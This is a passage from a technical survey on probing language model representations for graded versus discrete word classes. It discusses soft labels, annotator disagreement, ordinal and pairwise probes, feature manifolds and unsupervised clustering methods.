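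| Adverb | Adjective | 20 | plain, clear | Mostly tagging errors, as in "makes it plain that" |

Kutuzov and colleagues read the misfits both as signs of inconsistent annotation and as support for graded membership, and each reading is plausible for different words. The corpus tags "£70" as a noun and "1776" as a numeral, and they find no persuasive reason for the difference. In the English treebank of Universal Dependencies, where annotators split such amounts into a number and a symbol, this type of error occurred only once, which is good evidence that the annotation caused it. The participles and the roughly 500 words confused between noun and adjective are better candidates for graded membership. However, the probe's mistakes look alike in all these groups, and Kutuzov and colleagues could only tell them apart by reading the words.

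The vectors are static, so the one for "disillusion" as a verb may lie near the adjectives only because most of its uses are passive, even if each use clearly belongs to one class. The vectors were also trained with tags, so the labels had shaped them before any probing. Kutuzov and colleagues trained a second set without tags, but they analysed the misfits only for the first set. A probe using the second set correctly tagged 84% of tokens in the Universal Dependencies test data without using their context.

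### Bridge words in French and Chinese

Silai uses features that a linguist can read directly to look for misfits. She describes each combination of dictionary form and tag by the words it connects to in a Universal Dependencies treebank, such as how often the French verb "manger" ("to eat") depends on a noun or has a singular word depending on it. She leaves out the word's own inflection and its relation to the word it depends on, because annotation conventions tie these closely to the tag. She then finds up to 20 other words with the most similar profiles and checks their tags.

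Let *p*(*C*) be the share of these neighbours that belong to class *C*, weighted by similarity and corrected for the size of each class. A word's *purity* is the share with its own tag. Its *entropy* measures how widely the neighbours spread over the classes:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*C*) ln *p*(*C*).

The French adjective "issu" ("issued", "descended") has a purity of 0.13 and an entropy of 0.39. This is the entropy it would have if the other 0.87 of its neighbourhood were a single class (−0.13 ln 0.13 − 0.87 ln 0.87 = 0.39), and that class is verbs. Silai calls words with low purity and low entropy *bridge words*, because annotators put them in one class while their use resembles that of one other class. The Chinese word for "some", which annotators tag as an adjective, has a purity of 0.07 but an entropy of 1.57. Its neighbours come from many classes, so it is not a borderline case between two.

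French adjectives have an average purity of 95% and Chinese adjectives only 60%, against about 8% for neighbours drawn at random. Adjectives make up 90% of French verbs' neighbours from other classes, mainly because of participles. The verb "intituler" ("to title"), for example, has a purity of 7%. Determiners make up 26% of Chinese adjectives' non-adjective neighbours and verbs only 17%, even though Chinese adjectives can form a predicate without a verb like "be" and so can appear where intransitive verbs do. Silai attributes the overlap with determiners to the fact that adjectives, numerals and classifiers (words that accompany a noun when it is counted) can fill the same slot before the noun.

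Differences in the data may explain some of the large gap between the languages. The French treebank has about 400,000 tokens and the Chinese one 123,000. French words also carry gender and number, which give the method more features for separating classes. Some of Silai's readings of single words are also overstated. She describes the Chinese adjective for "diverse" as surrounded entirely by verbs, but its entropy of 0.68 means its neighbourhood contains at least two classes.

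Purity describes how a word is used across a corpus, as do Kutuzov and colleagues' vectors. The French verb "isoler" ("to isolate") occurs almost only as a participle in the treebank. Its low purity may show that French participles are borderline, or that they behave like ordinary adjectives but the guidelines class them as verbs. The study did not use a language model, so it does not show how a model represents these words, but it provides a list of words whose individual tokens are worth probing.

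### Soft labels

Suppose ten annotators tag the same token, and seven choose VERB and three NOUN. A majority vote stores VERB, while a soft label stores the proportions 0.7 and 0.3. If the probe gives VERB the probability *q*, its loss with the majority label is −ln *q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1. With the soft label, the loss equals the average over ten copies of the token, seven labelled VERB and three NOUN, so it is lowest at *q* = 0.7.

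| Probability of VERB | Loss with soft label | Loss with majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.010 |

If 70% of annotators place a word in the category, the loss against the majority label is 0.357 nats for a prediction of 0.7 and only 0.010 for a prediction of 0.99, so training penalises the prediction that matches the annotators. This results from taking the majority vote, not from using hard labels in themselves.

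Even ten annotators give a rough estimate. If their choices are independent, a 7 to 3 split gives a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93% for the underlying rate. With two annotators, a soft label can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A probe can partly compensate for this imprecision by pooling many similar tokens, if their representations are also similar.

Soft labels are useful only if disagreement follows a pattern. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, had people with linguistics degrees tag newspaper text, conversations and tweets without guidelines, using 12 tags. At least two people tagged each of 500 sentences or tweets per text type. They confused the same pairs of tags in every text type, such as adjective and noun for "stone" in "stone lion", or determiner and pronoun for "my" in "my house". When confusions were ranked by frequency, the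 correlation between two text types ranged from 0.64 to 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. Lay people recruited online made similar confusions, and their ranking on newspaper text had a correlation of 0.49 with the experts'.

Plank and colleagues also collected cases from the newspaper text where the same word had conflicting tags, and asked three linguists with doctorates whether each tag was plausible in its context. Only about 20% of the conflicts were errors. When nine members of a linguistics faculty chose their preferred analyses for ten of the disputed examples, they disagreed on eight.

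These results make it unlikely that most disagreement comes from carelessness, but they do not show that the categories are graded. A linguist who calls "my" a determiner may think it is wholly a determiner, while a colleague may be just as sure it is a pronoun. Both draw a sharp boundary between the categories, but in different places. A soft label for "my" would then measure the proportion of annotators who hold each view.

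A 7 to 3 split can therefore mean several things:

- **Gradience.** In "his painting the house", all ten annotators may notice both the possessive and the direct object, but weigh them differently.
- **Ambiguity.** In "the Duchess was entertaining last night", seven may imagine a witty Duchess and three a hostess, with no one in any doubt.
- **Error.** In "the author makes it plain that", three may tag "plain" as an adverb by mistake.

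More context would settle the ambiguity, and a second look should correct the error, but annotators might still disagree about "painting" after both. Asking them which other tags they find acceptable would help, since someone who sees a borderline case might accept two for the same reading. Software is a poor substitute for asking annotators. Plank and colleagues trained classifiers to separate errors from debatable cases using only the form of the words, but the better one detected errors with an F-score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of only 71%.

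### Training with disagreement

Collecting many labels for every token is expensive, so Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Learning part-of-speech taggers with inter-annotator agreement loss*, estimated disagreement from a small sample. Two annotators tagged each of 500 tweets without guidelines and agreed on 88% of the tokens. From the remaining tokens, the researchers calculated how often people confuse each pair of tags. They then trained a tagger on larger sets of tweets with ordinary hard labels. Whenever the tagger made a mistake, they multiplied the correction to its weights by

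1 − *P*(annotators confuse the two tags),

so that confusing a particle with a preposition led to a smaller correction than confusing a noun with a verb.

On tweets from outside the training sets, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. The new tagger also slightly improved a program that uses tags to divide sentences into phrases, and it improved name finding on two of three data sets. The small gains are not surprising, because the formula as written can shrink a correction by at most 6%. This limit is half the 12% of tokens on which annotators disagreed, across all pairs of tags combined, because the formula averages the two orders in which a pair can occur.

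Unlike soft labels, this method reduces the penalty for a mistake by an amount that depends only on the pair of tags, not on the token. The tagger receives the same penalty for confusing adjective and noun on "stone" in "stone lion" as on "happy" in "happy lion", though only the class of "stone" is in dispute. The tests also measured accuracy against hard labels. Plank and colleagues therefore show that information about disagreement can make a tagger more robust, but not that the tagger's scores follow the degree of disagreement on individual tokens.

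### Separate properties in place of a class

Soft labels still place a token on a scale between existing classes. Researchers can instead replace the class label with labels for the properties that led linguists to propose the class. They have tried this with *semantic roles*, which describe how each participant is involved in an event. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the agent, Mary the recipient and the book the theme. Linguists disagree about how many roles there are, much as they do about word classes.

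In 1991, the linguist David Dowty proposed replacing lists of roles with two clusters of properties. *Proto-Agent* properties include acting on purpose and being aware, and *Proto-Patient* properties include changing state. A participant can have any number of properties from either cluster, so some participants are better agents than others, and the roles don't need a border between them.

*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) compares probes for this scheme with probes for three schemes that use discrete roles. PropBank uses a few numbered roles that stay close to syntax. VerbNet uses about 30 general roles, such as Agent and Instrument, and groups verbs by their grammatical behaviour. FrameNet defines separate roles for each type of situation, such as Buyer and Seller for a purchase. The same English sentences, and a smaller set of German ones, had labels from all three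 discrete schemes, so differences between these probes could not come from the text.

The researchers froze a multilingual version of BERT and gave a linear probe two vectors, one for the verb or other word that denotes the event (the *predicate*) and one for the participant. Each vector was a weighted average over all layers:

**e** = γ Σₗ *a*ₗ **e**ₗ,

where **e**ₗ is the vector from layer *l*, the weights *a*ₗ add up to 1, and γ sets the overall size. The probe learned these weights during training, separately for the predicate and the participant. A large weight means that the probe relied on that layer. For comparison, Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained probes for simpler properties, such as word identity and syntactic relation, and checked whose layer weights were most similar.

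| Scheme | Roles, English | Accuracy, English | Roles, German | Accuracy, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | 10 | 71% |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | 29 | 73% |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | 300 | 59% |

The three probes have similar accuracies in English but different layer weights. For the participant, all three relied on roughly the same layers as the syntax probe. For the predicate, the PropBank probe again relied on these layers, while the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers that carry information about word identity. This fits the way VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles, which is according to groups of similar predicates. A study that used only one scheme to find where BERT encodes semantic roles would therefore have reached an answer that depended on the scheme.

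The German results show that the name of a labelling scheme is not enough to predict a probe's results. In German, the PropBank probe gave results similar to those of the other two. Its labels came from a FrameNet-annotated corpus that others had converted to PropBank's format, and they are consistent only within each type of situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suggest that this led the probe to rely on groups of similar verbs. They did not test this explanation by relabelling the data, but it fits the corpus's history and its larger number of roles.

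For Dowty's scheme, the researchers used a data set in which participants have a numerical rating for each of 11 properties. For example, "I" in "I saw a cat" has a volition rating of 2. They trained a separate probe for each property to predict its rating as a number. The average squared error ranged from 0.47 for being sentient to 1.29 for existing as a physical object, or typical errors of about 0.7 to 1.1 rating points. It is hard to judge how good these results are without knowing the error from always guessing the average rating.

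Some of the property probes weighted the participant's layers much as the role and syntax probes had. Almost all of these were probes for Proto-Agent properties that earlier research had found to favour grammatical subjects. A probe with a single Agent label could not have shown that only some properties of agents follow this pattern. But the ratings came from a separate data set, smaller than the one with the role labels, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych's comparison between graded properties and discrete roles is less controlled than the one among the three role schemes.

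The same method would suit word classes. For "painting" in "his painting the house", the labels could be its yes-or-no results on the five noun and verb tests. Annotators have to judge some results, such as whether the phrase could contain an adverb, since it doesn't have one. A treebank already records others, such as whether the token has a direct object.

### Matching the labels to the question

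Hard labels are best for questions about clear members of a class, such as which layer first separates "table" from "eat". They exist for hundreds of thousands of tokens in many languages, and other researchers can repeat the experiment with the same data. They can also help find possible cases of gradience, as Silai's bridge words show, if someone checks them by hand. For borderline tokens, researchers should report the rule that determined the label, because a probe's agreement with the label may show only that the rule is learnable.

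Soft labels are useful for testing whether a probe is uncertain about the same tokens as people, because they provide values between 0 and 1 to compare with the probe's probabilities. They work best when annotators have no strict rules for the disputed cases, since a rule can produce complete agreement on a token that every annotator finds doubtful. Collecting ten labels for each of 1,000 tokens requires 10,000 judgements, so it makes sense to reserve soft labels for constructions that linguists dispute.

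Separate property labels are the only ones here that can distinguish a word with two verb properties and one noun property from a word with one of each. This makes them the natural choice for testing Croft's view that the properties need not add up to a class at all. Someone still has to choose the properties, which was the point of Croft's objection to Aarts, and a different list could give different results. But the language model has to process the sentences only once, so a researcher can train probes for all three kinds of label on the same saved vectors and check whether a finding about "painting" holds for all of them.

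## Choosing between a class, a rank and a scale as the probe's output

After collecting vectors and labels, the researcher has to choose the type of output the probe gives. Softmax, the usual choice, gives a probability for each class and treats the classes as unordered. But if the boundary between nouns and verbs is gradual, a gerund such as "painting" in "his painting the house" should fall between the two. A rank, a number on a scale, and a comparison of two tokens are alternative outputs that build in this order.

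Ranks and scales also impose a structure, though they seem better suited to graded categories. A probe that outputs one number places every token on a line, whether or not the language model arranges the tokens that way. A researcher who chooses this output because they believe categories are graded will get graded scores even if the model's categories are discrete. The fair way to choose is to train probes with different outputs on the same vectors and compare them on held-out data.

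### Ranks, scales and pairs

Suppose annotators sort tokens into three levels: noun, in between, and verb. *Ordinal regression* computes a single score *s* = **w** · **h** for each token and learns two cut-points, θ₁ and θ₂, that divide the line of scores into three stretches. The probability that a token is at level *k* or below is

*P*(level ≤ *k* | **h**) = σ(θₖ − *s*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)).

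With cut-points at −1 and +1, a token with a score of 0 has a probability of σ(−1) = 0.269 for "noun" and σ(1) = 0.731 for "noun" or "in between". This leaves 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462 for "in between" and 1 − 0.731 = 0.269 for "verb". At a score of 2, the probabilities are 0.047 for "noun", 0.222 for "in between" and 0.731 for "verb".

In ordinal regression, the cut-points can be any distance apart, so the levels need not be evenly spaced, but the same direction **w** has to separate nouns from the middle level and the middle level from verbs. Softmax has separate weights for each class. If "takes an article" and "takes an object" have different directions in the model, as they might on Croft's view, softmax can use one at each border, while ordinal regression has to use a single direction for both.

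When the cut-points are less than about 1.39 apart, "in between" is never the most probable level, even for a token exactly halfway between them. A researcher who labels each token with its most probable level would then find no borderline tokens. Checking where each token's score falls relative to the cut-points avoids this.

*Linear regression* predicts a number directly,

*ŷ* = **w** · **h** + *b*,

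and training minimises the average squared error, (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)². The researcher has to give each level a number, and the probe treats the distances between those numbers as real. The four uses of "painting" show how much this matters. Ranked from noun to verb, they get 1, 2, 3 and 4. Scored by verb tests passed minus noun tests passed, they get −3, −2, 1 and 2. The step from "his painting of the house" to "his painting the house" equals the others in the ranking but is three times as large in the test counts. Linear regression would fit the two sets of numbers differently, whereas ordinal regression would give the same result for both, because it uses only their order.

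A *pairwise* probe needs no levels at all. Annotators say which of two tokens, *A* or *B*, is more verb-like, and the probe fits the Bradley–Terry model:

*P*(*A* above *B*) = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B), with *s* = **w** · **h**.

If "painting" scores 1.5 in "his painting the house" and 0.5 in "his painting of the house", the probability that the first is more verb-like is σ(1) = 0.731. As with softmax, only the differences between scores matter, so the scores have no zero point and cannot show where the border between nouns and verbs lies. They still put all the examples in a single order, so no set of scores can reproduce the annotators' answers if they judge *A* more verb-like than *B*, *B* more than *C*, and *C* more than *A*, perhaps because they rely on a different test each time.

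Pairwise comparison suits properties that exist only in relation to something else. Six is larger than one, for example, but it does not belong to a fixed class of large numbers. In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained pairwise probes on thirteen language models to predict which of two integers was larger or, for seven of the models, which one the model picked. Averaged over models and layers, the probes were right on 83% of pairs, against 75% for a method that measures how close each number lies to two fixed sets of examples. With positive and negative emotions, which do fall into two sets, the lead shrank to about one percentage point. The pairwise format cannot explain the whole gain on numbers, because another probe that also compared two scores, but was trained with a different loss, was right on only 72% of pairs.

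The four outputs also differ in how they treat ambiguity. Suppose ten annotators place words on a three-level scale from adjective to verb. All ten choose the middle level for one token, but five choose adjective and five choose verb for "entertaining" in "the Duchess was entertaining last night". The table shows the prediction that fits each token best.

| Output | All ten choose the middle | Five adjective, five verb |
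|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
| Ordinal regression, cut-points −1 and +1 | 0.269, 0.462, 0.269 | 0.269, 0.462, 0.269 |
| Linear regression, levels 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise comparison | near the middle | near the middle |

Only softmax distinguishes the borderline token from the ambiguous one, even though it treats the levels as unordered. It can do so because the annotators had a label for the middle. With only two tags, softmax might fail too.

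### Levels of language proficiency

Foreign-language proficiency is a good case for comparing probe outputs because its levels have an agreed order, from beginner to advanced, but no agreed distance between them. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained five kinds of probe on 6,049 learner texts from nine corpora in seven languages. Each text had one of five levels, from A1 to C+, which follow the Common European Framework of Reference. The probes' input came from seven embedding models, which represent a whole text as one vector.

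Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used three linear probes (linear regression, ordinal regression and softmax) and two small neural networks, one predicting a number and the other a class. They first held out 20% of the texts from all nine corpora. In a second experiment, they trained on eight corpora and tested on the ninth. A baseline used only text, sentence and word length.

They scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa and macro-F1. Kappa measures agreement with the true levels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It penalises an error by the square of its distance from the true level, so predicting C+ for an A1 text is penalised sixteen times as much as predicting A2. Macro-F1 averages the F-score over the five levels and counts all errors alike. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, the model they examined most closely, at each probe's best layer.

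| Probe | Kappa, familiar corpora | F1, familiar corpora | Kappa, new corpus | F1, new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.672 | 0.437 | 0.404 | 0.249 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.696 | 0.455 | 0.426 | 0.282 |
| Softmax | 0.703 | 0.549 | 0.497 | 0.296 |
| Neural network, number | 0.720 | 0.537 | 0.464 | 0.297 |
| Neural network, class | 0.734 | 0.593 | 0.468 | 0.268 |
| Baseline | 0.446 | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.257 |

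On familiar corpora, the three linear probes differ by at most 0.03 in quadratic weighted kappa but by up to 0.11 in F1. Kappa penalises near misses only lightly and treats the five levels as equally spaced, as linear regression does. F1 ignores the order of the levels, as softmax does. Reporting only one of these measures therefore partly determines which probe scores best.

The neural classifier had the highest kappa on familiar corpora for six of the seven models. This could suggest that proficiency levels form separate clusters, but the network for Qwen3-4B has about 6.6 million parameters and trained on fewer than 5,000 texts, so it may simply have fitted those corpora more closely. The results on new corpora support this second reading. There, each of the five probes had the highest kappa for at least one model, and linear regression did so for three. (For one of those three, Gemma,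 the published scores for ordinal regression and softmax are identical throughout, which may be a copying error.)

All the probes did much worse on new corpora. Their average kappa over all models and layers fell 35%, from 0.587 to 0.379, which was only 0.043 above the baseline. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of each corpus, such as its language and topics. In the Italian corpus, 96% of texts are at A2 or B1, while in one of the English corpora, 76% are at B2 or above, so a probe can predict the level fairly well by identifying the corpus, without measuring proficiency.

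Differences in labelling may also have contributed to the failure. One Portuguese corpus takes the level from the course the learner attended, while the English corpus just mentioned converts pairwise comparisons by 37 judges into levels. B1 may not mean the same thing in both, so the failure does not prove that the embedding models lack a general representation of proficiency.

A word-class probe can take the same shortcut, because treebanks differ in genre, language and local tagging habits. If a probe places gerunds between nouns and verbs in one treebank, it should be tested on another that was not used in training to see whether it does the same there. The study is less useful for deciding which output suits word classes, because proficiency levels are ordered by design and each vector in the study stands for a whole text. Nobody has established that word classes have an order, and adjectives,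 nouns and verbs could just as well form a triangle as a line.

### Grades of relevance

Researchers can also turn a graded property into a class by choosing a cut-off. Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, using 11,386 pairs of search queries and passages. People had graded each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. Grade 1 means that a passage is related to the query but does not answer it, so it is the borderline case.

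They asked six language models to grade every pair and saved the vector at the last position of the prompt. They trained one logistic regression probe that counted grade 1 as relevant and another that counted it as irrelevant. A third probe used ordinal regression on all four grades. No query appeared in both training and test data.

Across the six models, the binary probes reached a kappa of 0.33 to 0.38 when grade 1 counted as relevant and 0.24 to 0.32 when it counted as irrelevant. The ordinal probe scored 0.32 to 0.44, but this does not show that relevance is graded inside the models, because Bernardelle and colleagues scored the ordinal probe with quadratic weighted kappa and the binary ones with plain kappa, which gives no credit for near misses. A fair comparison would add up the ordinal probe's probabilities for all grades above a cut-point, turn the sum into a yes or no, and score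 that with plain kappa too. One ordinal probe can supply both binary answers this way. In the worked example above, a token with a score of 0 has a 0.731 probability of being above the lower cut-point and a 0.269 probability of being above the upper one.

The cut-off can also reverse a conclusion. For Qwen3.5-9B, the probe agreed with people better than the model's written grades did when grade 1 counted as relevant (0.364 against 0.306), but worse when it did not (0.324 against 0.375). These gaps are about as large as the variation between test sets, so the reversal may be partly chance. It is still a reason to run a word-class probe twice, once with verbal gerunds labelled as nouns and once as verbs, to see whether a finding depends on the guideline.

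The four grades and their order came from the graders' instructions, so the study cannot show whether a language model has a graded category where the annotation has only the labels NOUN and VERB.

### Features on curves and circles

Ordinal, linear and pairwise probes all read one direction in the representation. Some features do not fit on a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They numbered the days α = 0 to 6 and trained a probe with two outputs to predict the point

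(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

Changing a day's position on the circle also changed how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as "Which day comes two days after Monday?", so the models use the circle to answer them.

A straight line cannot represent this arrangement. If Monday is 0 and Sunday is 6, linear regression has to put them at opposite ends, although they are neighbours on the circle. Projecting the circle onto the line through Monday and the centre gives Tuesday and Sunday the same position, so a probe along that line could not distinguish them. A softmax probe with seven classes can classify every day correctly, because each day is at its own corner of a heptagon. But its accuracy would be the same if the days were in random order, so that accuracy would not reveal the circle.

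The representation of a feature with two ends can also be curved. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a continuous one-to-one correspondence between a feature's values and their representations. A scale would then be represented as a curve, a cycle as a loop, and a set of discrete values as separate points. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve that winds through several dimensions, in almost exact calendar order (rank correlation above 0.99).

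Modell and colleagues suggest that models represent such features as curves because each layer relies heavily on linear operations. Suppose a scale *z* runs from −1 for nouns to +1 for verbs, with gerunds at 0. If the vector contains only *z*, a linear score with a threshold can separate the verbs from everything else but cannot pick out the gerunds. If the vector also contains *z*², the linear score 0.25 − *z*² is positive only when *z* is between −0.5 and 0.5, where the gerunds are.

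If words are plotted as points (*z*, *z*²), nouns lie at (−1, 1), gerunds at (0, 0) and verbs at (1, 1). A linear regression probe can still predict *z* perfectly from the first coordinate, so its held-out error would not reveal that gerunds lie off the straight line between nouns and verbs. The midpoint of that line is (0, 1), where this example has no words, yet the probe gives it the same score as a gerund. A middling score therefore shows only that a token lies halfway in one direction, not that it resembles a gerund.

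Researchers can fit the curve itself. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a method that learns two maps from labelled examples. One maps a feature's value to its place on the curve, and the other maps the whole vector to the subspace that contains the curve. The method assumes that the feature's value is independent of everything else in the text. Word classes badly violate this assumption because "the", for example, is nearly always a determiner, so the probe could fit a curve to particular words instead of their classes.

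To compare shapes on held-out data, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, express each hypothesis as a set of distances *d*ᵢⱼ between labels. For separate classes, the distance is 0 within a class and 1 between any two classes. For a scale, it is the difference between two values. The method learns a linear map *W* that brings the distances between representations as close as possible to *d*ᵢⱼ, and then measures the remaining mismatch, or *stress*, on new examples:

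*S* = Σ (‖*W***h**ᵢ − *W***h**ⱼ‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ)² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ².

Lower stress means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues applied this to dates, durations and other expressions of time, and found lines, circles and clusters for different features. They repeated the comparison over many splits of the data and tested whether the best shape fit significantly better than the others, because the stress values were often very similar.

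The four uses of "painting" would make a suitable test. If they are four unrelated classes, every pair should be equally far apart. If they are equal steps on a scale, the two ends should be three times as far apart as neighbours. If the test counts are right, the distances between neighbours should be 1, 3 and 1, which puts the ends 5 apart. The researcher would need many verbs besides "paint", with some left out of training so that the map could not succeed by memorising words.

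A curve may fit the labelled points well even if the model represents nothing between them. Engels and colleagues found that the weekdays mostly formed seven clusters, but that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards its neighbours in Mistral 7B, as expected if the model represents time on a continuous scale. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that interpretation. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a weekday's representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours.

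Gupta and colleagues also examined 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. At first the representations of each day were widely scattered. They then replaced the weekday in each excerpt with the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removed the effect of the preceding words. This left seven clusters with little between them. The smooth circle came largely from the curve that researchers had drawn through seven averages.

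Weekdays are a discrete set, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so their result does not predict what happens with colours or word classes. The equivalent test for nouns and verbs would be to swap clear nouns, gerunds and clear verbs into matched sentences, subtract what the sentences share, and see whether the gerunds spread out along the curve or form their own cluster.

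## Methods that look for categories without being given them

The probes described so far learn from labels that name the categories, or at least put tokens in order. If these labels introduce the assumption of discrete classes, a method that derives categories from the data might avoid it. Four methods come close, but all leave some decisions to the researcher, such as the maximum number of classes, how firmly each token must belong to one, or which tags define a group. Any of these decisions can produce tidy categories from graded data.

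### Hidden classes in a yes-or-no task

In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) trained probes on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a grammatical relation links two words. In "her sister sold the paintings", a relation links "sold" to its object "paintings", but none links "her" to "paintings". Annotators had labeled the type of each relation (subject, object and so on), but the probe's training data left these labels out. The probe could sort the linked pairs into up to 32 hidden classes of its own, which the researchers then compared with the annotated types. They call this method *latent subclass learning*.

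Let **h** be the probe's input, which here combines the vectors of both words. Each hidden class *i* has its own weights and a score *s*ᵢ = **w**ᵢ · **h**. The probability of a yes is

*P*(yes | **h**) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)) = Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ) / (1 + Σᵢ exp(*s*ᵢ)).

This is a softmax over 33 classes in which "no" has a fixed score of 0 and the other 32 together make up "yes". With three hidden classes and scores of 2, 0 and −1, their exponentials add up to 8.76, so the probability of a yes is 8.76/9.76 = 0.90. Given a yes, the three classes have probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

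The yes-or-no answer depends only on the total, so the probe could put every pair into one class and lose nothing. Michael and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss. Let *C*(**h**) be the probabilities of the *N* hidden classes for one input, and let *H* be entropy:

- batch term: log *N* − *H*(average of *C*(**h**) over a batch of inputs)
- instance term: average of *H*(*C*(**h**)) over the same batch.

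The batch term is lowest when the inputs as a whole are spread evenly across all the classes. The instance term is lowest when each input is assigned to one class with certainty. Both terms had a weight of 1.5 in the main experiments. With equal weights, lowering the sum of the two terms is the same as raising the mutual information between the inputs and the hidden classes.

The table shows how each term affects probes for grammatical relations in BERT-large. F1 measures how well the hidden classes match the annotated types. Diversity is the effective number of classes in use. Uncertainty is the effective number of classes the probe spreads a single word pair across, so 1 means complete confidence.

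| Probe | F1 | Yes-or-no accuracy | Diversity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the annotated types | 0.84 | 0.93 | 21.94 | 1.77 |
| Hidden classes, no added terms | 0.18 | 0.94 | 3.50 | 2.07 |
| Batch term only | 0.15 | 0.94 | 29.83 | 12.33 |
| Instance term only | 0.15 | 0.94 | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| Both terms | 0.22 | 0.86 | 14.96 | 1.35 |
| Everything in one class | 0.11 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

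An F1 of 0.22 is far below the supervised probe's 0.84 but not necessarily a failure, because the annotated types are only one way to divide up the relations. In the main experiments, subjects, objects and other dependents of the verb tended to share classes, as did determiners, adjectives and other words that precede their noun.

Michael and colleagues describe their test as highly specific but low in power. When a probe for names and other entities gives dates a class of their own, as it did with BERT (F1 of 0.70), that is good evidence that dates stand out in the representations, because no label identified them. Failing to find a category is much weaker evidence that the representations lack it. The annotated types did have a small influence, however, because the researchers compared settings of the two terms by their F1 against those types.

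### Confidence as a training target

With both terms, the hidden-class probe's average uncertainty is only 1.35 classes, lower than the supervised probe's uncertainty about the annotators' types (1.77). This may not mean that BERT sorts grammatical relations into distinct kinds, because the instance term trains the probe to be confident. With the batch term alone, uncertainty is 12.33. The added confidence comes with lower yes-or-no accuracy, which falls from 0.94 to 0.86 when both terms are present.

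The method partly builds in clean classes, as the invented models A and B show. Model B spreads its tokens evenly from −1 to +1. A probe with two hidden classes could make the probability of the second rise evenly from 0 at one end of this line to 1 at the other. The batch term would then be 0, because the classes are equally common overall, but the instance term would be 0.5 (with natural logarithms). If the probe instead cuts the line at 0 and assigns each half with certainty, both terms are 0. Training therefore favours the cut, although model B has no gap at 0. Both terms can also reach 0 for model A, which has two tight clusters, so low uncertainty cannot distinguish the two models.

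The main experiments fit this explanation. Across all the language models and tasks, diversity ranged from 1.1 to 22.8 classes, while uncertainty stayed between 1.00 and 1.27. The representations and the task evidently affect the number of classes but hardly affect their crispness. One task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, and its annotation has only one positive label. The probe on BERT-large still produced the equivalent of 15.6 classes for this task, with an uncertainty of 1.27.

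High uncertainty is not a reliable sign of gradience either. The batch term depends only on averages, so a probe can satisfy it by dividing every pair of words evenly among all 32 classes. Without either term, uncertainty is 2.07, but the loss then does not depend on how the probe divides a yes among the classes.

The size of a number is a matter of degree, but the probes on BERT and on ELMo, an older model that also computes vectors from context, separated small numbers from those above about seven. The annotation does not make this distinction. The probes may have divided a continuum because the instance term favours a division, but there may also be a real gap, since texts use small numbers differently from large ones. Repeating the training with weaker instance terms would help to decide, because a real gap should keep the two groups apart even when the probes gain little from being confident.

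Michael and colleagues did not apply the method to word classes. A suitable yes-or-no question would be whether a token is a content word, which would leave the probe to separate nouns from verbs without labels for either. One could then compare gerunds with clear nouns and verbs at the same strength of the instance term. If the probe's predictions were less certain for gerunds at every strength, the term alone could not explain the difference.

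### Merging tokens that share a tag

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, group representations by their position without training a classifier. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Treat every token as a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two closest clusters with the same tag, measuring from one average vector to the other.
3. Merge them, unless the merged cluster would overlap with a cluster that has a different tag.
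4. Repeat until no further merger is possible.

Two clusters overlap if their *convex hulls* do. The convex hull of a set of points is the region inside a skin stretched tightly around them. To test for overlap, the program looks for a flat boundary that completely separates the two clusters. If such a boundary exists, the hulls do not overlap.

DirectProbe therefore still uses labels, although it doesn't use a classifier. It can split a tag into several clusters, but it can never put a noun and a verb in the same cluster, so there are always at least as many clusters as tags.

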